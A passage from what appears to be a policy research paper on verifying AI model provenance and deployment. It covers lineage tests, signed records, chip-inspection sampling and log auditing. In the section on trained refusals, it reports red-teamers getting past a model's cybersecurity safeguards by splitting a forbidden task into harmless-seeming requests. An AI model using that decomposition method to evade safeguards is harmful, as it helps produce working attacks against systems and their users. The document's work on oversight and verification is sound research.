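The 5 per cent limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two medical models trained on similar texts might agree unusually often even though neither descends from the other. The test could then wrongly conclude that one does, and adding prompts would not correct the error.

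Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 published models of 30 million to 4 billion weights, which are small models by the standards of commercial services. With 3,000 prompts, their test found 80 to 90 per cent of the real links between models (its recall), and 90 to 95 per cent of the links it reported were real (its precision). Adding prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up weaker resemblances between unrelated models. On the larger of their two benchmarks, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56 to 77 per cent and cut precision from 95 to 92 per cent.

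The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent on one benchmark and below 10 per cent on the other, which included many specialised models. Tests of a coding model need other coding models as controls, or the similarities common to all coding models will look like evidence of descent.

### What the error rates mean in a search

Precision also depends on what share of the suspect models are derived. In the larger benchmark, 383 of the 531 models were derived. A regulator searching a public collection for descendants of one model would expect a much smaller share.

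Suppose that the regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 20 are really derived. The test has 85 per cent recall and wrongly flags 2 per cent of unrelated models. (The 2 per cent is an assumption, since Nikolić and colleagues report precision instead of a false-alarm rate.) Then

real descendants flagged = 20 × 0.85 = 17

unrelated models flagged = 980 × 0.02 ≈ 20

More than half of the flagged models are not descendants, and the test misses three that are. With the benchmark's mix of models, the same test would be right about 99 per cent of the time. A flag should therefore lead to further investigation rather than be treated as proof. The regulator could demand the weights of the 37 flagged models and run Zhu and colleagues' tests, which can be set to a far lower false-alarm rate.

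*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reduces the errors by choosing better questions. The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 that the source model gets wrong and unrelated models rarely get wrong in the same way. The source model must also choose the same wrong answer, by a clear margin, when the options are reordered. Good models share correct answers whether or not they are related, so an unusual shared error is better evidence of descent. The method takes its name from the similar practice of reconstructing a manuscript's family tree from variants that copyists passed on.

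In tests on 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. In the regulator's search, those rates would produce about 18 descendants and 10 false alarms. The method by Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4 per cent of the related pairs at the same false-alarm rate, largely because many suspect models received questions in a chat format while some source models received plain text. When every model received plain text, their method was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, but Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

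Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the only basis for a claim. Stemma's questions come from a public set, so an owner who knew the method could train a model to answer them differently. Nikolić and colleagues likewise assume that nobody is trying to evade their test. This assumption is risky for a Verifier facing the covert adversary described earlier, which cheats when it expects to go unnoticed.

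#### Several possible parents

A tester can also work in the other direction, comparing one suspect model with many possible ancestors. If the tester checks 50 unrelated candidates separately, each with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. A model may also have more than one real ancestor, because developers fine-tune already fine-tuned models or merge two models into one.

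In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test all the candidates together. They measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's, then test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. To estimate the effect of chance, they repeatedly shuffle the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and redo the calculation. If the closest candidate stands out, they move it into the provenance set and test the rest, stopping when none does.

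With enough prompts, the set provably contains every true ancestor in the pool with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96 per cent of the time and held 2.1 models on average. Guaranteeing that the set excludes unrelated models requires the further assumption that every true ancestor resembles the suspect more than any unrelated candidate does. An ancestor missing from the pool can't appear in the set, so this method also depends on a complete pool.

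### Signed records of origin

Statistical tests infer a model's history from resemblance. A signed provenance record states that history directly and identifies who vouches for it. Different parties can sign at different times:

- During data preparation and training, software at the company doing the work signs a record of each step. In *Atlas* (2025), a proposed system of this kind, the records cover changes to the data, the weights and the settings. Each one contains hashes of the records for its inputs, so together they form a chain from data to deployed model.
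- When a build finishes, the service that ran it can sign a summary. Under SLSA, a widely used framework for software, this names the service and lists its instructions, its settings and the hashes of the components it used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).
- At release, the publisher signs the finished weights file. NVIDIA does this for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes.

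*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how publishers who use Sigstore, a public signing system, no longer have to guard a secret signing key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, signs the file and adds an entry to a public log. A user later checks the file against the log. *Sentry* (2025) adapts this process to models and datasets.

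Unlike the statistical tests, signed records can show that model B came from model A and not the reverse, when the work took place, and who is responsible if the account is false. But a signature proves only who made a statement, so the start-up in the licence dispute could validly sign a record that omits the parent model. Statistical tests do not rely on the start-up's cooperation, so they can still provide strong evidence that the weights descend from a model missing from the record. The start-up would then have to explain the omission.

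Even an accurate provenance record leaves out the later part of a model's history. A Sigstore signature is the same wherever the publisher uploads the file, so it doesn't show which site a user downloaded the file from. SLSA doesn't cover how the file gets from the build to the user, or what the user does with it.

### Models changed after the verified run

An office often runs a modified version of the model that a developer trained. In the housing example, the supplier might take the developer's model, fine-tune it on past decisions and then quantise it, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. Such changes affect each kind of evidence differently.

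| What the office receives | Same hash as the original? | Do the weights link it to the original? | Does the original training transcript describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A quantised copy | No | Yes | Yes, except for the rounding |
| A fine-tuned version | No | Yes | Only up to the start of fine-tuning |
| A new model trained from scratch on the original's outputs | No | No | No |

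Chen and colleagues measured how well the link between a model and its parent survives changes to the weights. Trace stayed at 1.000 when they quantised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to 8 bits per weight, when they quantised it to 4, and when they set 30 per cent of the weights to zero. Quantisation changed the directions of the matrices, with alignment at 0.947 for the 8-bit version and 0.357 for the 4-bit one. A lineage test can therefore correctly identify a model's parent even when the weights have changed considerably.

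The developer's transcript proves less about a model that has since been fine-tuned. Suppose a Verifier has repeated parts of the original run and confirmed that the data contained no personal files. The supplier then fine-tunes the model on 50,000 housing applications. The transcript still describes the parent model accurately, but the finding about personal files no longer holds for the model in use, and the benchmark scores the Verifier measured may not hold either.

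More records can close this gap. The supplier can keep a transcript of the fine-tuning, starting from the verified weights, and the Verifier can check it as it checked the first transcript. Quantisation is easier to check, because a Verifier with the original weights can repeat the rounding and compare hashes, if the conversion gives the same result every time. But someone has to produce a new record after every change, and the developer cannot control whether later owners do so.

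### What a perfect match would establish

If a provenance test never made a mistake, the Verifier would know which model it was looking at and where that model came from. That would be enough to settle a dispute about copying or to find every model that inherited a known flaw. The Verifier would still have to confirm that the same weights ran behind a live service.

A provenance test alone cannot settle a dispute about how a model is used. Nikolić and colleagues mention reports that Llama 3.1 had been used for military work, in breach of its licence. A test could confirm that the model was Llama 3.1, but civilian users download the same weights, and their copies would also pass. Similarly, if a developer offered one model with two levels of safeguards, the test would give the same result for both.

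Better tests reveal even less about how a model is deployed, because their designers want them to ignore how the operator has set it up. Zhang and colleagues tried Stemma on 91 set-ups with different instructions, assigned roles, document sources and sampling settings. It found 93.5 per cent of the related pairs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Such a test would match both offices A and B to the developer's model, even though only office A follows the rule.

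## Why the same training evidence fits both a permitted and a prohibited use

Evidence about how the developer trained the model would not help the ministry tell office A from office B either, however thorough it was. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The training transcript and the weights are fixed before anyone uses the model, and inference does not alter them.
2. Whether an operator keeps a deployment rule depends on facts that can vary while the transcript and the weights stay the same.
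3. A test that uses only the transcript and the weights must treat two operators alike if they have the same transcript and the same weights.

If these premises hold, no such test can distinguish an operator who follows the rule from one who breaks it with the same model. A test here is anything a Verifier could do with the evidence, including repeating the whole training run, reading all the data and trying the weights on every known benchmark. The last premise is a point of logic, but the other two are claims about how people build and use models, and both need some qualification.

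### Why such a test does no better than chance

Write E for the training evidence, and let a test return either "violation" or "no violation". Chance may play a part, for instance in the choice of segments to repeat, so let a be the probability that the test returns "violation" when given E. Both offices supply the same E. Office A keeps the rule and office B breaks it, so

false-alarm rate = probability of "violation" for office A = a

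miss rate = probability of "no violation" for office B = 1 − a

false-alarm rate + miss rate = a + (1 − a) = 1

Deciding whether to flag each office by tossing a coin gives a rate of one half for each error. Flagging every office avoids all misses but accuses every honest office. The ministry can lower one error rate only by raising the other by at least the same amount. Running the test many times doesn't help, because any rule for combining the results is itself a test with some value of a.

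Such a test would not deter cheating either. Suppose it flags an office with probability 0.9, whether or not the office cheats. That risk would normally be high enough to deter office B from cheating, but office A faces the same risk while being honest. Both expect to lose 0.9L, where L is the penalty, and office B also has a one-in-ten chance of keeping what it saved on salaries, so cheating remains the better choice however large the penalty is.

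In practice, operators who break a rule may tend to use different models from those who keep it. A test can then do better, up to a limit:

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − D

D is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each possible finding turns up in the training evidence of some share of rule-breakers and some share of rule-keepers, and D is the largest difference between those two shares. It is 0 if every finding is equally common in both groups, as with offices A and B, and 1 if some finding turns up for everyone in one group and no one in the other. Several objections to the argument amount to reasons to expect D to be well above 0 for some rules.

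### One set of weights in different configurations

Benchmark results show how much can change while a model's weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, the software that sends it each new state of the game and carries out its moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published the model's scores on two harnesses on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

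| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, so the gap between them is not entirely due to the harness. But the harness alone changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI changed those two settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI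 has an interest in settings that make its models look good, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

These comparisons assume that the same model name means the same weights. That assumption isn't needed for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

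Fable's cybersecurity safeguards use a detector that reads the model's internal activity to screen all traffic, and a separate model to judge whatever the detector flags. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. With the safeguards off, Mythos turned known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic gives no such figure for Fable, whose safeguards consistently intervened in the cybersecurity tests, so it performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8.

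The same training transcript would describe both products, the model with the extra safeguards and the model without them. If a rule allowed only vetted organisations to use the model without the extra safeguards, a Verifier could repeat the entire training run and still not know whether Anthropic was following the rule.

Written instructions alone can also have a large effect. Anthropic tested the shared model without operator instructions, and again with the instructions from its consumer chat service. Neither test included the additional safeguards Anthropic applies to the public product.

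| Test | No instructions | Chat service instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate conduct throughout conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |

The share of harmful answers in the first row fell from 5.33 to 0.47 per cent. The figures in the second row are less precise, with margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points, but their ranges don't overlap.

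### Purpose and setting

A complete record of the configuration would still leave out some facts that deployment rules depend on. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) places most requests to a model in a grey zone, where the same output may be harmful or harmless depending on who asked and why. An explanation of a flaw in a hospital's software can help staff repair it or an intruder exploit it. The weights, the configuration and the answer could be identical in both cases.

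Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the same model may screen job applicants or draft emails, and that only the screening may need an independent evaluation. They would attach each finding to a particular service or decision process and record its permitted uses, its users and who has the authority to decide. A finding would not automatically apply to another workplace, group of users or purpose, because changing any of these can change a system's risks and performance.

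Kalkar and colleagues did not test this advice on institutional design in an experiment, but their list includes the one fact that distinguishes office A from office B. No record of the weights or the configuration would contain that fact.

### Models that learn from their own use

Using a model usually does not change its weights, but some operators retrain their models on records of how people used them. The weights then depend on that use, and the transcript of the new training run contains traces of it.

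Evidence about one training run can be evidence about an earlier deployment. Suppose the supplier retrains the housing model every month on the offices' final decisions. In office A, officers overrule the model in 8 per cent of cases, so their records show final decisions that differ from the model's results. In office B, the two always agree. A Verifier who read the training data could notice this and would have good reason to look more closely at office B.

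This kind of evidence covers only past use, and an office could change its procedure the day after the new weights arrived. The supplier also decides which records to include. If office B knew what the Verifier was looking for, its clerk could reverse one case in twelve at random, and its records would look much like those of office A. Repeating the training run would confirm that the supplier trained the model on those records, but it wouldn't show that an officer had read the files.

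Frequent retraining also makes it harder to know which model the training evidence describes. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and ordinary access to their services were generally not enough to verify that customers received the model that someone had evaluated. If a provider replaces the weights without notice, a Verifier may have excellent evidence about a model that is no longer in use.

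### Limits on what a model can do

Training does rule out some deployments. If the housing model can only sort application forms, nobody can use it to write malicious software, and a Verifier could establish this from the weights without seeing any queries. Shavit's proposal would let governments require safety training before release, as well as limit benchmark scores. Safety training can have a high upfront cost that developers would otherwise avoid, but Shavit argues that once a rule has forced them to pay it, they may prefer to use the safer version. A training rule can therefore have some influence on deployment, provided that the developer has no other reason to want the unsafe version.

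It is hard to show that a model will stay within a limit once it is in use. Suppose a rule banned models that score above 70 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limit at every effort setting with the Standard harness but exceed it at every setting with the Provider Adapter harness. An inspector who tested only with the Standard harness would approve a model that operators could take far past the limit without further training. A test result is more convincing when inspectors have tried hard to push the model past the limit, using good tools and some additional training, and it still falls far short.

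#### Trained refusals

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and these refusals are part of the weights. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such refusals can do much to prevent misuse. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that a model lacks the context it would need to judge a request, so it will help some people who mean harm and refuse others who don't. They would put defences where attackers use the output, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

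*AI safety is sometimes a model property* disputes the general claim that safety is not a model property, arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. This seems right, and it is consistent with the argument about training evidence. A model's refusals can make a harmful use harder or less common, but they do not establish what a particular operator is doing.

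Tests of Claude Fable 5.1 illustrate both points. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack the model's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable alone. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective. But in ten sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and Fable answered them. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack after a weaker model supplied the missing steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, so Fable may have added little. Still, each answer was acceptable by itself, and only the testers knew how they would use the answers together. The tests covered Fable's whole system of safeguards, so they may well overstate the protection that the refusals trained into its weights would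 give alone.

For the housing rule, the developer could train the model to end every answer with "This is a recommendation. An officer must decide." A Verifier could find the training examples in the transcript and check that the model had learned to add this statement, but Office B's clerk would still confirm the whole batch without opening a file.

#### Copies outside the developer's control

A model's refusals are even weaker once its developer publishes the weights, because other people can fine-tune the model to remove the refusals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer has no central point from which to observe how people use or adapt their copies. The developer also cannot withdraw the model. It can look for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar models it runs itself or modified copies on public sites, but it cannot see most use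 of the downloaded model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is more hopeful, and describes identification techniques as helping to trace both where and how people use particular models. The claim about where is easier to defend. If investigators find a copy of a model on a weapons manufacturer's computers, a fingerprint can prove which model it is, and the discovery is evidence of how someone intends to use it. But that evidence comes from where they found the copy, since the same fingerprint on a university's computers would suggest a quite different use.

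### Specialised training as evidence of intent

A Verifier who can inspect the training data might also learn something about what the developer wants the model for. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule against models specialised for military purposes could limit training on certain data, such as data about weapons.

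A likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is. It is the probability of a finding if the Prover breaks the rule, divided by the probability of the same finding if the Prover keeps it. Suppose that an agreement allows a type of model for civilian research but not for designing weapons. From other information, the Verifier puts the chance that a laboratory is breaking the rule at 20 per cent. It then finds weapons data in the laboratory's training transcript. If 60 per cent of rule-breakers and 20 per cent of rule-keepers train on such data, the likelihood ratio is 3, and

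prior odds = 20/80 = 1/4

new odds = 3 × 1/4 = 3/4

new probability = 3/(3 + 4) ≈ 43%

The finding more than doubles the probability the Verifier assigns to a violation and would justify an inspection, but the laboratory is still more likely to be following the rule than breaking it. To raise that probability from 20 to 95 per cent, the Verifier would need a likelihood ratio of 76. If it flagged every laboratory that used weapons data, it would have a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent and a miss rate of 40 per cent. These rates add up to 0.6, which is better than chance and the lowest total possible when D is 0.4.

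General-purpose models provide much weaker evidence. Their developers train them on text about almost everything, so some material about weapons is likely to appear whatever the developer intends. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the probability stays near 20 per cent. The ratio is exactly 1 for the two housing offices, because they use the same model.

A Prover can also weaken the evidence on purpose. If it knows that inspectors will search the training data for weapons manuals, it can leave them out and give the finished model access to them as a data source. The manuals are then part of the configuration and don't appear in the training transcript. Baker and colleagues add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, in which case the specialised model might fall outside a regime built to monitor large ones.

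### Banning a model instead of a use

Governments could avoid the problem by forbidding a type of model altogether, since a model that nobody trains can't be deployed. Shavit's framework is well suited to this. Complete evidence that a Prover has carried out no forbidden training run is also evidence that it isn't using a forbidden model it trained itself, but it can't rule out a copy obtained from someone else.

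A ban also prevents every legitimate use of the model. That may be acceptable for a system built to attack power grids, but few people would give up a model that can process housing applications because an office might use it to decide them.

Shavit compares regulating training to controlling uranium. The same types of centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, depending on how long they run and how operators arrange them. The comparison works for training, because a forbidden run has a different transcript from a permitted one, but not for deployment. Inspectors can measure the physical difference between weapons-grade uranium and reactor fuel in a sample, whereas a model's weights are the same whether its operator follows the rules on its use or breaks them.

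Training evidence can therefore rule out some deployments, but it can't identify which of the remaining ones an operator has chosen. Tying the weights to approved hardware would rule out more, but both housing offices could run the model on approved chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats verifying deployment as a separate task that begins after training, and proposes basing it on receipts for inference.

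## Why methods that catch large training runs miss individual uses

The ministry could inspect the chips that run the model instead of relying on the training evidence. Under Shavit's framework, inspectors already examine chips, and they can expect to detect a forbidden training run after checking a small fraction of them, because a large run occupies so many chips for so long that random checks soon find one it has used. A single use of a finished model may occupy part of one chip for a few seconds, so random checks would probably miss it.

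### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates how many chips a Verifier must inspect to find at least one that holds a snapshot of the weights from a forbidden run. Write q for the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds such a snapshot. Then

q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tm / T)

The terms are:

- H, the computation in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP);
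- a, the FLOP that one chip can do in a day;
- T, the length of the run in days, so that H/aT is the number of chips it needs;
- C, the number of chips the owner has;
- f, the average number of snapshots per chip per day;
- Tm, the number of days between rounds of inspection;
- p, the probability of detection that the Verifier wants;
- s, the number of chips to inspect in each round.

Snapshots come at random moments, so the chance that a chip logs at least one between rounds is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). If the Verifier inspects s chips, the chance that every inspection misses the run is (1 − q)^s, and the formula gives the s that lowers this to 1 − p. The formula includes the factor Tm/T because a longer run gives inspectors several rounds in which to find it.

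Take a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP that an owner of 100,000 chips finishes in 30 days. The chips are H100s, a data-centre model from NVIDIA that Shavit credits with 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. With one snapshot every ten days, monthly inspections and a target of 90 per cent:

computation needed = 9.9 × 10^24 / 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 115,000 chip-days

chips needed = 115,000 / 30 ≈ 3,800, or 3.8 per cent of the stock

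chance that a chip holds a snapshot = 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95 per cent

q ≈ 0.038 × 0.95 ≈ 0.036

s ≈ log 0.1 / log 0.964 ≈ 63

Inspecting 63 chips out of 100,000 is therefore enough. Shavit's table gives 771 inspections a year for a run of this size, also about 63 a month, but that figure is for an owner who spreads the run over a year and uses only 314 chips.

The two answers are so close because the run takes about 115,000 chip-days and leaves about 11,500 snapshots however the owner arranges it. Shavit found that training for up to 100 times longer on fewer chips lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for less time raises it. A smaller run does more to help the owner avoid detection.

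| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 |

These figures slightly overstate the guarantee. A snapshot taken before a run passes the legal limit is not evidence of a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, and defines H as the computation done after a run passes the limit.

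Several owners could also pool their chips so that each contributes only a few. To guard against this, the Verifier would have to sample the world's chips as if they had one owner. Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed to catch the largest training runs therefore seems manageable.

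### The same formula for one chip

Now suppose that the supplier runs the housing model for office B on one of those 100,000 chips for the whole month. The chip's share of the stock is 0.001 per cent, so

q = 0.00001 × 0.95 = 0.0000095

s = log 0.1 / log(1 − 0.0000095) ≈ 240,000

The Verifier would need more draws than there are chips, which is possible because the formula allows the same chip to be drawn more than once. Even if inspectors never repeated a chip, they would have to inspect about 94,700 of the 100,000 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the snapshot.

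Finding it wouldn't help much either. Shavit considers inference a particularly straightforward case for snapshots, because the Verifier could check the weights in a chip's memory much as it would check those from a training run. But here the office is allowed to use the weights, and a snapshot from a chip serving office A would contain the same numbers.

One snapshot is enough to catch a prohibited training run, because the Verifier can check the training transcript behind it to see whether the run broke the rule. When a lawfully trained model is in use, a snapshot of it lets the Verifier confirm only that the training was lawful, not how the model is being used.

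### How little computation a use requires

Running a language model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, a rule of thumb that Baker and colleagues use when they estimate the cost of inference. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 70 billion weights therefore takes

2 × 70,000,000,000 × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 70 billion times as much computation as a single model answer that takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. An H100 could in theory do the arithmetic for that answer in 0.14 seconds, though real services are slower and process many requests together. Even if the answer took ten seconds, a chip that logs one snapshot every ten days would have about a 1 in 86,000 chance of logging one while producing it.

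The housing office is small by this measure too. If it handles 50,000 applications a year, and each file with the model's answer is 10,000 tokens long, the year's work takes 7 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 could finish that in about 19 hours at its theoretical maximum speed, or in eight days at a tenth of that speed. In eight days, the chip would log less than one snapshot on average. Offices A and B would also use the same amount of computing power, because the officers in office A do their extra reading themselves.

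The size of a training run is a reasonable, if rough, guide to its risk because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Researchers dispute how long this will hold, but it gives a regulator some reason to worry more about a run of 10^26 FLOP than one of 10^22. The computation needed for a single use is not a similar guide to the harm it can do. A model deciding an application needs very little computation to output "refuse", yet a family may lose its home as a result. Writing a 50-page story takes far more computation and usually affects nobody but the person who asked for it.

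#### Room left over in the accounts

A Verifier can also look for forbidden training by adding up chip-hours. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the Verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. This argument works only if a violation would need many chip-hours.

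Suppose that the Verifier can account for 99 per cent of the time on 100,000 chips over a month. The remaining 1 per cent is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all month, or 30,000 chip-days. That is only about a quarter of what the example training run needs, so the Verifier could rule out a secret run of that size during the month. But the same 1,000 chips, working at a tenth of their theoretical speed, could produce nearly two billion unlogged 1,000-token answers, more than a benefits office would need for all its decisions.

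Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could go undetected within the margins of error of methods that estimate computation from power use and other physical measurements. They expect any method based on sampling and approximation to have trouble telling small violations from statistical noise.

One of the more promising ways to prevent secret training deliberately allows inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Training a large model across many groups would then be impractical, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data after each step. The slow connections can easily carry text, so each group could still answer questions. The design is sensible for stopping large training runs without shutting down useful services, but it doesn't restrict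 how those services are used.

### Finished facts and standing conditions

The claim "This model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP" describes a finished event, so if it's true of a set of weights today, it will still be true of them in ten years. Training them further would produce new weights with their own training history. A Verifier can check the claim once, even months after the run, because the snapshot hashes stay on the chips.

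The condition "this model is used only with human approval" has to hold every time someone uses the model. Office A could meet it during an inspection on Monday, and a manager could turn on a setting the next day that confirms each batch automatically. The ministry could not learn of that change from the inspector's report, even though the report accurately described Monday.

If inspectors visit the office on 12 randomly chosen days out of 250 working days in a year, and the manager turns the setting on for a single day, the inspectors have about a 5 per cent chance of being there that day. This assumes that they arrive without warning and that nobody can turn the setting off after they arrive but before they check it.

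The distinction doesn't match the one between training and deployment perfectly. A promise never to train a model above some limit is also a standing condition, which is why Shavit has inspectors return every month. That promise is easier to check because breaking it takes a minimum amount of computing, whereas one person can change a setting in the housing software in a few seconds. An owner who used all 100,000 chips could finish the example run in little more than a day, but would leave traces on so many of them that about 20 inspections would give a 90 per cent chance of finding one. Using only a few chips would leave fewer traces but make the run much longer.

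Some claims about deployment are finished facts, such as "The model returned 'refuse' for this file on 3 March" or any statement about a period that has ended. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of an owner who combines the receipts for a set of chips to show that nobody used them for AI during a given month. A Verifier can turn a standing condition into a series of finished facts, one for each month or each case, but it then needs evidence for each fact, and that evidence has to cover what the rule is about. A month of receipts for computation would show when the housing model ran, but would not cover the approval, which happens afterwards at the clerk's desk.

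### What sampling a log can find

If the operator logs every use, the Verifier can inspect records instead of chips. Baker and colleagues propose this for large deployments, with the Verifier repeating the computation for a random sample of inputs. The number of records needed, n, follows from the same reasoning as the number of chips:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − v)

where v is the share of logged uses that break the rule. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, the results are:

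| Share of logged uses that break the rule | Records to check |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2.3 million |

This helps the Verifier in one respect, because the size of the log hardly matters. Checking 2,300 records is enough to look for a 1-in-1,000 problem whether the log contains a million entries or a billion. An office that routinely broke a rule would have little chance of escaping detection, provided the records showed the violation.

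Rare violations are much harder to catch. If an operator needs only one forbidden answer and hides it among a million ordinary ones, a sample of 2,300 records has a 0.23 per cent chance of including it. In the terms Aumann and Lindell use for covert adversaries, cheating would remain worthwhile unless the penalty were more than 430 times the gain. Sampling can also miss a single false segment of a training run, but a developer who falsifies one segment out of 100 can change only a small part of the run, whereas one answer may be all an operator wanted.

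The table also assumes that a checker recognises every violation in the records they check. If they noticed only one violation in five, the 1-in-1,000 case would require about 11,500 records. They may notice an even smaller share when the rule is about purpose, and in office B they would notice none, because every record would be marked "confirmed by clerk".

Sampling also can't find violations that aren't in the log. If v is zero, the chance of finding one is zero for any n, so the Verifier has to check separately, on the machines or their network connections, that the log is complete.

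#### What operators keep

Providers already record some of this information. Ansari examined four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) and found that all of them count the tokens in each request and bill customers accordingly. These counts help measure how much computation a customer uses. They don't show what the customer asked or what happened to the answer, and offices A and B would receive identical bills.

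Records of content are more sensitive and often don't last as long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari, and customers can arrange for it to keep no content. A Verifier who came once a year and relied on those logs would find at most the last month's records. Ansari also points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

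Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text for a month would add on the order of 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model on it. They are more concerned about confidentiality, since the text could include medical files or classified intelligence, and they list several ways to reduce the risk. Customers could store their own records, or the Verifier could pick a random sample from a list of hashes so that the operator had to keep only the sampled records.

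Another of their options is to exempt anyone who owns only a small amount of data. These customers would declare that they had followed the rules, and the Verifier would check a sample of them to confirm that they were small. This is reasonable for a regime concerned with huge deployments, because an impractical number of small customers would have to conspire to evade it. But a housing office could well fall within the exemption, and the ministry would again have to rely on the manager's word.

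### Deployments as large as a training run

Popular AI services occupy thousands of chips for months, so a Verifier can look for them as it would for a training run. If a company used 3,800 of its 100,000 chips to serve a model, the same 63 inspections a month would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot of that model's weights on at least one chip.

This would be enough for some rules. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agreement that nobody may deploy a powerful model widely until someone has evaluated its risks and judged them manageable. Running unapproved weights on thousands of chips would break that rule regardless of what customers asked the model, so the Verifier would need to know only which weights were running and on how many chips.

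More uses may become visible in this way as operators spend more computation on each task. Ansari describes how a model can make up for less training by producing many attempts at an answer or reasoning for longer, sometimes using about as much computation as a small training run. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls built into chips, warns that the line between training and inference may become unreliable as a boundary for regulation. Most of the controls it covers target training, and distinguishing training from inference depends on the two producing different patterns of chip activity. A regime that counted heavy inference as well as training would catch some uses that current thresholds don't cover.

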